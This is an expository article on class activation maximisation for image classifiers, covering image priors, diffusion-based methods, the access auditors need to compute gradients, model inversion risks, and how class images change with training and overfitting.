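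Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, which helps to produce a single coherent object. Codes from convolutional layers, however, gave repeated fragments, perhaps because each number describes only a small part of the picture, so the search would have to coordinate many numbers to draw one robin instead of four. Fully connected layers, by contrast, already combine information from the whole image.

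Nguyen and colleagues tried random values for the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so a recognisable class image is not evidence of an especially high score.

The generator was trained only on ImageNet, but it also produced good images for a network trained on 205 kinds of places. It did less well with some other architectures, and with the faces of people and animals. To check whether the generator had memorised photographs, Nguyen and colleagues compared synthetic images with the nearest training images of the same class, in pixels and in CaffeNet's features, and found no copies.

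### Where pixel priors fail

The hand-made priors depend heavily on the layout of a photograph, which point clouds lack. A point cloud describes a three-dimensional object as an unordered list of points, each with its coordinates. Two consecutive points in the list may lie at opposite ends of a car, so smoothing the differences between them makes no sense.

In *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs* (2023), Tan tested priors on PointNet, a network that classifies point clouds, using a dataset of 12,311 3D models in 40 classes. Squared penalties, blurring and total variation all failed to produce recognisable shapes. Tan attributes this to the points' lack of order and the sparse features that these networks learn.

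Tan then searched over the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape into 128 numbers and rebuilds it. This gave recognisable objects. The plain autoencoder was stable but produced nearly the same shape every time. A version with a discriminator, which learns to tell generated shapes from real ones, gave more variety but sometimes produced unrecognisable shapes. Adding noise during training made the results more stable while keeping the variety.

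Tan's composite measure rewards strong responses, variety and closeness to real objects:

| Prior or starting point | Composite score |
|---|---|
| No prior, starting from zeros | 2.84 |
| No prior, random start | 3.85 |
| Squared penalty | 2.66 |
| Blurring | 2.38 |
| Total variation | 2.67 |
| Plain autoencoder | 4.71 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator | 4.37 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator and noise | 4.89 |

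The second row is a reason for caution, because people could hardly recognise anything in those shapes. Part of the measure is a standard distance between the features of real and generated objects, which was 0.016 for both those shapes and the plain autoencoder. Tan found that this distance partly measures how spread out the points are.

Starting the search from a real object gave the clearest outlines, but Tan rejected it because the outlines came from that object and not from the network. The same objection applies less strongly to the autoencoders, which had learned to draw real objects before the search began.

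### One step towards the class, one towards realism, one of noise

All these priors fit into a single formula. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image, high for something like a photograph and low for noise. The images wanted are both plausible and likely to belong to the class, so they have a high value of $p(x)P_c(x)$. Nguyen and colleagues set out an update in their 2019 survey that searches for such images:

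$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon_1\frac{\partial \log P_c(x)}{\partial x} + \varepsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + N(0,\varepsilon_3^2)$$

The first term moves the image towards the class, the second moves it towards realistic images, and the third adds a little random noise for variety. Plain ascent has only the first term, which amounts to treating all images as equally probable, so noise is as acceptable as a photograph. The squared penalty adds a second term in which $p(x)$ is a bell curve centred on the average image. The 2016 generator method also uses the first two terms, but applies them to the code. *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which followed it, uses all three terms and a learned prior for the code, and produces more varied images.

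*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that classify tissue images. It obtained its most recognisable class images by maximising the raw class scores over 8,192 rounds, although the formula uses the log probability.

Without the noise term, the search climbs to a peak that may not be typical of the images around it. Suppose each of the 154,587 values in a colour picture independently follows a bell curve centred on grey, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable picture is plain grey, but a random draw almost always looks like television static and lies about 393 units from grey, because the small deviations add up. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue on these grounds that activation maximisation can produce extreme images that do not represent what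 a unit normally responds to.

### Diffusion models as priors

The newest priors are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Many of them take a text prompt describing the desired picture.

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi et al., 2024) optimises a soft prompt, a list of numbers that takes the place of words but need not correspond to any. The gradient runs from the classifier back through the diffusion model to these numbers. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla et al.) restricts the search to real words, so people can read the resulting prompt as well as look at the image. It maximises the log probability for classes and the plain activation for hidden units.

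Both methods can show only what some prompt can produce. Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck, and argue that it matters most for hidden features that are hard to put into words. Their own method, EnergyDPS, does without a prompt. At each cleaning step, it estimates the finished picture, calculates how strongly that picture activates the chosen feature, and nudges the noisy image along the gradient. The aim is to draw images from

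$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets its weight against realism.

One study compared EnergyDPS, *Diffexplainer*'s method and MACO on 100 randomly chosen features of the vision model DINOv3, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, *Diffexplainer*'s method 1.95 and MACO 1.92. The study was small and tested hidden features, not classes. It also measured how clear the images were, and a clear image can still mislead people about the network.

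With a diffusion model, the result can also depend on yet another network. *DAM* (2024) applies a diffusion model to three-dimensional objects. The early, noisy shapes are unlike the classifier's training data, so its gradients can be misleading. Guiding the process with a second copy of the classifier, trained on noisy shapes, greatly improved the results, but the shapes then partly reflect what the copy learned.

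### Does a feature come from the network or the prior?

A stronger prior makes the image easier to read. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey that powerful priors may also be more likely to produce misleading images, because it is unclear whether a feature comes from the prior or from the network.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (June 2026) trained a convolutional network on microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and Parkinson's patients. They then used activation maximisation to visualise features extracted from the network. During the search, they applied random shifts, rotations and resizing, and penalised absolute pixel values "to promote dark backgrounds".

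The resulting images show structures such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus, which Park and colleagues take as support for the biological meaning of the features. The clusters may well come from the network, but the dark background is not evidence of anything it learned, because the penalty favours it. The dark background also makes the images look more like real fluorescence micrographs. The size of the visible structures depends partly on the settings Park and colleagues chose. They varied the weighting of the waves and the size of the shifts to control how fine-grained the images were, using four values for each and three random starts, which gave 48 versions per feature.

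Zhou and colleagues generated images to activate one feature while also rewarding agreement with a fixed text, measured with CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and texts match. Across four images, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation therefore doesn't establish that everything visible in an image matters to the feature.

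The starting image can also act as a prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model and starts gradient ascent from an image already steered towards the feature, so whatever the ascent leaves unchanged comes from that image.

One can check whether a feature comes from the network or the prior by keeping the network fixed and changing the prior. An arm beside a dumbbell is more likely to come from the network if it appears under total variation, MACO and a generator than if it appears only with the generator. The check is weaker for anything that all the priors favour, such as smooth surfaces. Priors that favour natural-looking images also tend to leave things out. Zhou and colleagues concede that theirs may miss unnatural-looking evidence that the model relies on.

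### The split-class test

Another check is to keep the prior fixed and change what the network learns. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016 with networks trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs. They also used this check to test why some class images lacked a complete, typical object. Their method usually drew a single centred lamp for "table lamp", but the bus for "school bus" might be off to one side, and dog classes often gave patches of fur instead of an animal on four legs. Either the generator could not draw such objects properly, or the network had not learned a typical view of them.

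Nguyen and colleagues took five of these classes: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. For each, they moved the canonical photographs, which show the object in a typical full view, into a new class and left the rest in the original. They added altered copies of the images to bring each of the ten classes to about 1,300, the usual size. They then trained a new network on the resulting 1,005-class version of ImageNet.

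The class images for the canonical halves showed an entire school bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier and a tabby cat, both standing. Those for the other halves resembled the earlier, untypical images. The same generator produced both sets, so it could evidently draw a whole bus, but it did so only when the network had learned a class of whole buses.

The original training set points the same way:

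| Class images often not canonical | Canonical training images | Class images often canonical | Canonical training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The share of canonical photographs cannot fully explain the results, because cups (18%) and joysticks (19%) have nearly the same share but fall into opposite groups. The ten classes are also a small, hand-picked sample, and Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye.

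The canonical halves were also unusually uniform. Two per cent of 1,300 photographs is only 26, so the canonical school bus class must have consisted mostly of altered copies of a few pictures, which would make one fixed view easy to learn. The test is good evidence that the overall view of an object in a class image can come from the network, but it does not show where smaller details come from, such as road texture or sky colour.

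### Why one class can have several looks

The split classes also illustrate a more general problem, which is that images of the same class can look very different. A school bus can fill the frame, stand at its edge or appear only as a yellow panel with windows, and a network has to give all three a high score. Nguyen and colleagues call these distinct types of image "facets". They compare them to the different things that one neuron in the human brain responded to: the actress Halle Berry's face, pictures of her in costume and her written name.

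Gradient ascent tends to find one facet of a class at a time. Suppose the class score is the larger of two numbers, one for whole buses and one for yellow panels. Its gradient is the gradient of the larger number, so ascent keeps increasing whichever number starts out larger, even if the difference is slight. If starting images of random noise usually score higher for yellow panels, most restarts will produce yellow panels.

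The 2019 survey lists several ways researchers have tried to bring out the other facets. One is to sort a class's training photographs into groups of similar pictures and start a separate search from the average of each group. This requires the training photographs, and the average already contains the layout of its group. Another is to switch off some of the network's paths at random during the backward pass, so that different features guide different runs. A third is to reward an image for differing from one the search has already produced.

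The generator method offers a further option, which is to activate two classes at once. Simply adding their scores often fails because the easier class takes over. A search for "bell pepper" and "candle" may yield nothing but a pepper. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also penalised the difference between the two scores:

$$S_a(G(y)) + S_b(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert - \gamma\,\lvert S_a(G(y)) - S_b(G(y))\rvert$$

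Combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced images of people eating lobster from a plate, and combining "prison" with "candles" produced the outside of a prison at night. The researchers interpret these as facets that the single-class images had not shown. But the "candles" score also shaped both images, so the dinner table or the darkness may come from "candles" alone.

All these methods add their own settings. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how different two images should be, or how to measure the difference. A strong enough reward for difference will produce varied images even for a class that has only one look.

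## What access to the network the method needs

Class activation maximisation normally requires enough access to the classifier to run it and compute gradients through it. The people who trained the network have this access. Many others can only send it images and read its outputs, and how much they can do with the method depends on how detailed those outputs are.

### From labels to weights

| What the user can get | What it allows |
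|---|---|
| The label of the top class | Almost no search, because small changes to an image rarely alter its label |
| Class scores or probabilities | Evolutionary search, or gradients estimated from many queries |
| Gradients of a class score with respect to the input | The standard method |
| Weights and architecture | The standard method for any class or hidden unit, and changes to the network itself |
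| Training data | Nothing extra for the basic search, but help in explaining its results |

Suppose a user is searching for a "barbell" image, and the current image scores 5 for "dumbbell" and 3 for "barbell". A small change that raises the barbell score to 3.01 is an improvement, but the label is still "dumbbell", so a user who sees only labels cannot detect it.

Probabilities are far more useful, as long as they have enough decimal places. If changing one pixel raises a class score by 0.0001 and the class has a probability of 0.001, the probability rises by only about 0.0000001. A service that rounds to four decimal places would report no change.

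Writers on auditing use broader terms. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access black-box when users can only query a system and see its outputs, and white-box when they can also use its weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access lies in between, and outside-the-box access covers background information such as training data and documentation. Authors draw these boundaries differently. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, count a service that returns class probabilities as black-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put log probabilities and raw scores in the grey-box category. "Black-box access" can therefore mean that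 a search is practically impossible or only that it is slow.

### Why the software edits the model

The backward pass needs the weights of every layer and a record of which units were on, so whoever computes the gradient must have the whole network. The user does not need it, because a server could run both passes and send back only the gradient for the pixels.

Most software is written for users who have the model file. tf-keras-vis, which its front page describes as a toolkit for debugging, works on a complete Keras model, so its VGG16 example loads all 528 megabytes of the network's weights. The software then copies the model and replaces the final softmax function with a linear one, which outputs the class scores unchanged. Softmax has no weights, so this removes nothing the network learned. It lets the search use the class scores directly, whereas the original model outputs them only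 as probabilities. According to the tf-keras-vis guide, leaving softmax in place may obstruct the search. One way this can happen is that the gradient for an unlikely class vanishes.

A customer of a prediction service can't make this edit, but can partly undo softmax by taking logarithms:

$$\log P_a - \log P_b = S_a - S_b$$

The natural logarithms of the probabilities, 0.867 for "dumbbell" and 0.117 for "barbell", differ by about 2, which matches the difference between the original scores of 5 and 3. The scores remain unknown, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability the same. The customer can therefore look for an image that scores higher for the chosen class than for the others, but not for the image with the highest raw score.

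### Searching without the training data

The gradient step does not use training images. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, used this property in particle physics. They trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from ordinary collisions. They described each collision with 19 numbers and used fully connected networks, not convolutional ones.

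Roxlo and Reece ran gradient ascent from many random inputs and stopped each run when the chosen neuron's activation passed a threshold. Together, the end points traced something like a contour line on a map of the neuron's responses. They made these maps "without referencing the data at all", apart from the original training. One neuron responded to collisions with a lot of missing momentum and two energetic leptons pointing away from it. As a check, they built a crude formula from the five most important inputs, and it reproduced the neuron's behaviour reasonably well.

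Roxlo and Reece had the data and could have studied the real collisions that the network scored highest, but there might have been too few of these to reveal a pattern, and any pattern might only have been correlated with what the network used. In the synthetic inputs, variables that the network ignored kept roughly their random starting values, so they could disregard those variables.

Some information from the training set is still useful. Roxlo and Reece scaled each variable by its average and spread in the training data, so converting their synthetic inputs back into physical units requires those figures. For the same reason, Simonyan and colleagues had to add the average training image back to their class images.

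Image priors often use additional data. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that a strong prior makes the classifier's own training set unnecessary, which helps when that set isn't available. But the prior may come from a large collection of photographs. Some methods match the colour statistics of small patches from real images, and the generator with the 4,096-number code was trained on ImageNet. Starting the search from the average of a group of training images requires the classifier's own data, though.

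The training data matter more for explaining a class image than for producing it. Mordvintsev and colleagues produced images of dumbbells with arms using only the network, but to confirm their guess about the cause, they would have had to look through the training photographs.

### The price of estimating gradients

A user who can see class scores but not gradients can estimate them by finite differences. This means changing one pixel value by a small amount $\delta$, querying the network again and dividing the change in score by $\delta$:

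$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S_c(x + \delta e_i) - S_c(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. A 500-step search takes about 75 million queries. With internal access, the same search needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes.

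Fredrikson and colleagues measured about 70 milliseconds per query. At that speed, 75 million queries made one after another would take 61 days for a single class image. Their own images were much smaller, with 10,304 grey pixels, but at two queries per pixel each gradient still took about 24 minutes. They estimated a full search would take 50 to 80 days for their two networks with hidden layers. The searches had taken about 21 and 11 minutes with true gradients.

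A generator reduces the number of values to estimate. With a code of 4,096 numbers, one step takes 4,097 queries, and 500 steps take about 2 million, or 40 hours at the same speed. The user can make fewer queries by testing only a few random directions in each step, but the estimate gets much rougher. Twenty random directions capture on average only about 0.5% of the gradient's squared length.

### Evolutionary search

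Evolutionary search scores a set of images, keeps the best and produces new ones by combining and randomly changing their codes, so it doesn't need to estimate the full gradient. Neuroscientists use this approach because they cannot run a backward pass through a living brain.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the firing of neurons in macaque monkeys to guide the search. Each generation had 40 images. The ten best codes survived unchanged, and mutation and recombination supplied 30 new ones. After up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours, the synthetic images had become significantly more effective at making the neurons fire in 45 of 46 experiments.

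Before using the method on monkeys, Ponce and colleagues tested it on CaffeNet without using the network's weights. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) examined it on artificial networks in more detail. In one example, they maximised CaffeNet's class score for "goldfish" with 500 generations of 20 images, or 10,000 queries. The final image scored 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. At 70 milliseconds per query, this search would take about 12 minutes.

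Xiao and Kreiman also compared their genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate gradients from a limited number of queries. Both did better than the genetic algorithm on class scores when the network's outputs had no noise. With added noise resembling that of real neurons, the finite-difference method often failed to find good images, and the genetic algorithm performed best overall. Estimating gradients may therefore be better for an ordinary classifier that returns precise scores, at least when a generator produces the images.

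Without gradients, the user mainly loses the free choice of prior. Evolving individual pixels worked for only some ImageNet classes in the 2014 experiments. Evolution works much better with a generator, but the image can then contain only what the generator can produce. The user can try another generator, as Xiao and Kreiman did, but can't easily check whether a feature also appears under total variation or MACO.

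Evolution does have the advantage of producing thousands of related images with scores from low to high. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that these may reveal more about a unit than the single best image does.

### Gradients from a stand-in

Another option is to build a second network that imitates the first and take gradients through the imitation. Shinkle and Lescroart did this for the human visual cortex in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025). They ran film clips through the image classifier Inception V3 and used about 78,000 of its activations per frame to predict the brain responses of people who had watched the same clips. The prediction step was a linear regression, so the whole model was differentiable. They ran 2,500 rounds of gradient ascent on it to find images that should strongly activate particular brain regions.

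They tested the images on two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other. The stand-in clearly captured something about the brain, but less than its predictions implied.

Xiao and Kreiman describe the trade-off in using a stand-in for the network, which allows unlimited queries and efficient gradients but may be wrong outside the range of images used to build it. Class images usually lie outside that range. Their features also come from the stand-in, so if a developer's faulty network never learned to detect wheels, a stand-in based on a working public network might still produce images containing wheels.

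A stand-in network often works well enough for attackers. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were created on open models and then transferred. But an attack only has to produce the desired output, whereas a class image used for diagnosis has to show how the original network responds. As the fooling images showed, even two networks with the same architecture and training data can respond differently to the same synthetic picture. At a minimum, anyone using a stand-in should run the finished image through the original network to check whether it scores highly there too.

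### What an auditor can do

A developer, or anyone who downloads a public model such as VGG16, can use every version of the method. Customers of a prediction service usually get only a label and perhaps some probabilities, so they can't use the standard method. Which versions an outside auditor can use depends on the access the developer grants.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their choice can bias the results. With only queries, they also cannot study a system's components separately, get reliable explanations of its decisions or learn much about how to fix a fault. White-box access lets auditors use gradients to search for failures. For vision systems, these include the gradients with respect to pixels that class activation maximisation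 uses.

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an algorithm auditor who blogs as mathbabe disputes all five points. On this view, an audit should establish whether a system treats people badly, and the engineers should find the cause. Auditors don't have to invent inputs, because they can examine how the system has treated real people. If the system consistently passes a good set of tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter.

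The dumbbell classifier shows that gradients are most valuable for finding out what to test. If every test photograph includes an arm, the classifier can pass the tests even if it relies on the arm. A class image could alert the auditor to this possibility. Past records would help only if they included dumbbells without arms, and a new classifier has no records. Once the auditor suspects the arm, they can test the idea with queries alone, for example by submitting a photograph of a dumbbell on the floor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that queries also have the advantage of showing how the system would behave in practice. A class image shows its response to a picture that it would probably never receive.

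Auditors seldom get gradients. Charnock and colleagues report that companies with the most advanced AI models, which are mostly language models, often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. They propose three levels of access, with raw scores available from the second and full gradients only at the third. They believe the third level corresponds to the "more innovative" practices in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. An auditor who had to estimate an image classifier's pixel gradients at 70 milliseconds per query would need longer than that to produce one class image.

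### Why developers withhold access

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or that leaked models could be misused. Some also say deeper access is unnecessary. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways than source code access to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

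Keeping the weights on the developer's server doesn't fully protect them if users can request gradients. For a linear classifier, a single gradient reveals all of a class's weights. Deep networks are harder to copy, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to gradients and activations makes their parameters easier to reconstruct.

Access to a network can also threaten the privacy of the people in its training data. In a model inversion attack, someone uses access to a model to recover information about the data it was trained on. Fredrikson and colleagues did this with face recognition networks trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They started from a blank image and followed the gradient to maximise the network's confidence that it showed a particular person. This is class activation maximisation with the class probability as its target, and the resulting class image is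 a face.

They then asked online workers to pick the person out of five other photographs or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the workers were right 75% of the time, compared with less than 20% for guessing. The two networks with hidden layers gave blurrier faces and lower accuracy. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia considers such early results on neural networks unconvincing, but presents a version that uses a generative model to invert deep networks with high success rates.

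The risk depends on what a class contains. When each class is one person, a good class image must resemble that person. An ImageNet class such as "table lamp" contains photographs of many different lamps, and Nguyen and colleagues found no copies of training photographs among their generated images.

Withholding the weights doesn't always prevent the attack. Fredrikson and colleagues recovered equally good faces from the simplest network in about a minute using only the reported probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognisable, although the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt. The same rounding would hinder a customer or auditor estimating gradients for legitimate reasons.

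Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights. Auditors could send their code to the developer's server, perhaps after developing it on a mock version of the model, or work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Class activation maximisation suits the first arrangement well, because the server can run the whole search and return only the finished image. For a face recognition network, though, the developer may have to keep that image private.

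## Images from under-trained, well-trained and overfitted networks

Developers can generate class images at any point during training, and some software guides recommend doing so to check how training is going. *What is Activation Maximization?*, a guide to the keras-vis toolkit for visualising and debugging networks, suggests generating an image for a class such as "bird" to find out whether a network is overfitting, underfitting or generalising well. An underfitted network does badly even on its training images, for example because training stopped too early.

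The guide cites no experiment to support this check, which could work if class images became clearer as a network improved and worse as it overfitted. Experiments on networks in different states of training partly support this idea.

### One network at different stages of training

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on ImageNet with its usual settings and saved a copy of the network every 10,000 weight updates. They used their generator method to make class images from the copies. Over the first 200,000 updates, the images went from blurry to clear as accuracy rose.

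For "swimming trunks", images from early copies of the network showed people against a blue ocean, which gradually gave way to the garment itself at around 300,000 iterations. A network can classify many beach photographs correctly by detecting the sea, so a developer needs images like these, as well as rising accuracy, to tell whether it has learned to recognise the trunks or the sea.

The comparison is fairly clean because the architecture, the data and the generator stayed the same. But Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how closely image quality followed accuracy. The generator may also have exaggerated the trend, because it had learned from the features of a fully trained CaffeNet, and an early copy's features are still forming. Nguyen and colleagues thought this effect was limited, since the early copies still gave sensible images.

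### Networks that memorised their training images

To study overfitting, they also trained CaffeNet on only part of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs:

| Share of photographs used | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% | 79.8 |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% | 68.5 |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% | 22.1 |

All three networks had the same number of weight updates, so the first was trained on each of its photographs about ten times as often as the third. Nguyen and colleagues made three images per class from different random starts. The two overfitted networks produced worse images than the well-trained one, but the objects were still recognisable.

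Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Even the worst network was about 200 times better than that, so it must have learned real features of many classes, which helps to explain why its images still looked like the right objects. But this also makes class images a weak warning of poor accuracy. The 10% network misclassified four out of five new photographs, yet a developer with no better network to compare it with could easily have approved it on the basis of its images.

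The experiment also changed two things at once. The overfitted networks had memorised their photographs, but they had also been trained on a less varied set, and either could have made the images worse. Stopping the 10% network's training before it memorised its photographs would have helped to separate the two explanations.

A visible drop in image quality doesn't show whether a network is under-trained or overfitted. Both kinds of CaffeNet gave poorer images, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no visual feature that appears only with overfitting. The distinction matters because an under-trained network needs more training, while an overfitted one needs more data or less training. Comparing accuracy on the training photographs and on held-out ones does distinguish them, since an under-trained network has low accuracy on both, whereas the overfitted one had 100% on the training photographs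 and 20.2% on the held-out ones.

### Good images of classes the network gets wrong

Image quality also doesn't show which classes a network classifies poorly. Nguyen and colleagues compared the 15 classes with the highest accuracy to the 15 with the lowest, and the images for the worst classes looked just as good. They think low accuracy often comes from pairs of very similar classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "tiger" and "tiger cat". A network may have learned what sunglasses look like and still choose the wrong one of the two labels.

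For some pairs of classes, the problem is visible in the images. Synthetic images of Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, but so were the real photographs that scored highest for those classes. In preliminary trials, maximising the softmax probability instead of the class score gave the two elephants distinct patterns, though Nguyen and colleagues could not yet fully interpret them. The difference fits the formula for the probability's gradient, in which features shared by two likely classes cancel out. A table of how often the network mistakes each class for another would show such pairs more directly.

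### An easy task gives simple images

In *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017) tracked VGG16 as it learned a much easier task, telling tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers apart. They had 1,300 photographs per class and kept 400 of the 5,200 for validation. They trained one network from random weights and another from weights already trained on all of ImageNet. For the class images, they clipped extreme pixel values and applied a median filter every four steps. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

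| Starting weights | Epoch | Validation accuracy | Class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 60% | Uninformative |
| Random | 4 | 83% | Green lines for the frog, pink and brown shapes for the flamingo and hamburger, a horizontal coloured line for the pool table |
| Random | 23 | 93% | More complex patterns that still look little like the objects |
| ImageNet | 8 | 96% | Possible frog eyes, clearer flamingo shapes and hamburger buns |
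| ImageNet | 14 | 96% | Apparent red balls on blue or green felt for the pool table |
| ImageNet | 20 | 93% | Frog eyes in the flamingo image, pink necks in the frog and pool table images |

Within each run, the images generally became more detailed as accuracy rose. Both networks reached 93% accuracy, but their final images looked very different. The pool table image also changed between epochs 8 and 14 of the second run, while accuracy stayed at 96%.

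The network that started from random weights reached 93% accuracy, but its images looked little like a frog or a flamingo. A VGG16 trained on all of ImageNet produced clear eyes, necks, pool balls and buns for the same four classes. Such a network is less accurate on its own task, which is harder. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports an accuracy of 73.36% for a standard VGG16 on ImageNet.

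Punjabi and Katsaggelos conclude that a network develops features just complex enough for its task. Frogs, flamingos and hamburgers can largely be told apart by their green, pink and brown colours, so a network that only has to distinguish these classes has little need to detect eyes or beaks. A crude class image can therefore result from an easy task rather than poor training.

Overfitting seemed to have a distinctive effect on the images only at epoch 20 of the second run in these experiments. Accuracy had fallen from 96% to 93% while the error on the training photographs was still decreasing, which suggests overfitting. Features of one class also began to appear in the images of others. Punjabi and Katsaggelos suggest that this mixing may show how overfitting makes a network worse at telling classes apart, but say that this idea needs more testing.

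The evidence for this is weak. With 400 validation photographs, a drop of three percentage points means only about 12 more mistakes. They also show only one image per class at each epoch, so the frog eyes might not appear in a search from a different starting image. Nguyen and colleagues did not report such mixing in their networks, which were far more overfitted.

### Near-perfect accuracy and odd images

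Hohman and colleagues built ShapeShop to let users train small networks on simple shapes and see the class images immediately. The user picks the shapes, and each becomes a class with ten noisy copies as training data. All the networks reach more than 99% accuracy, but their class images differ widely. Hohman and colleagues generate the images without priors that would make them more realistic.

In the main example, a user trains a network on two classes, a vertical line and a horizontal line. The class image for the vertical line contains a dark horizontal line, so the network recognises one class partly by the absence of the other. When the user adds solid and hollow circles as classes, the dark lines fade. The correlations between the class images and the original pictures rise to 0.52 and 0.53 for the two lines. Adding two classes of noise raises them further, to 0.59 and 0.57.

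A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it has one training picture per class, $x_1$ to $x_K$, and all its weights start at zero. Softmax then gives every class a probability of $1/K$, and the first training step moves the weights for class $c$ in the direction

$$x_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j$$

This is the class's picture minus the average of all the pictures. With two classes, it equals half the vertical line minus half the horizontal one, so the horizontal line is as dark as the vertical line is bright. With four classes, the vertical line has a weight of 3/4 and the horizontal one −1/4, so the dark line is only a third as strong as the bright one. With six classes, it is a fifth as strong. ShapeShop's networks have hidden layers and train for many steps, so these fractions don't apply to them exactly, but the dark lines faded in the same way.

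Nothing went wrong in training the two-class network. If every picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, the absence of one is reliable evidence for the other. The odd class image would matter only if the network later had to handle other shapes. It would then be a useful warning of a problem that accuracy on the original task had not revealed.

The correlation and accuracy figures are less informative than they look. ShapeShop reports the absolute value of the correlation, so a class image with black and white swapped would get the same score as the correct one. An accuracy above 99% means little when each class consists of ten noisy copies of the same picture. The experiment shows that class images can differ between networks with the same accuracy, but it doesn't show which of those networks would do better on new kinds of pictures.

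Hohman and colleagues also use VGG16's image for "ocean liner" to argue that accuracy alone may not be enough to judge a network. They take the blurred object beside the ship as a sign that the network has wrongly learned to associate it with liners. They do not report testing whether the object raised the class score, which they could have done by painting over it and running the image through the network again. They had also not yet run a user study, so it was unknown whether ShapeShop helped people build better networks.

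### When training rewards detail

Two later comparisons found clearer images from the more accurate network, but in both cases the networks also differed in other ways. The first, *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* (Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos, 2020), compared an ordinary convolutional network with capsule networks on handwritten digits. A capsule is a group of units that together output a vector. The vector's length indicates how likely a feature is to be present, and its direction can describe properties such as tilt or thickness.

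Capsule networks are usually trained with extra layers that reconstruct the input from the output of the winning capsule. Training reduces the reconstruction error along with the error in classifying the digit. Punjabi and colleagues also trained a capsule network without the reconstruction task.

| Network | Error rate | Class images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.49% | Vague, with little more than an oblong for "6" |
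| Capsule, without reconstruction | 0.39% | Features hidden by a lot of noise |
| Capsule, with strong reconstruction | 0.28% | Clear digits, with both the loop and the tail of the "6" |

The three networks differ very little in accuracy and would make about 49, 39 and 28 mistakes on the 10,000 standard test digits. Punjabi and colleagues attribute the obvious differences between the networks' images to the complexity of the features, not to classification power alone.

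Much of the clarity seems to have come from the reconstruction goal, judging by the middle row of the table. To redraw a "6", a network has to encode the tail, even if the loop is enough to classify it. Without this goal, the capsule network still made fewer mistakes than the convolutional one, but its images were full of noise. Punjabi and colleagues propose adding a reconstruction goal to a convolutional network as well, which would show how much of the difference is due to the capsules.

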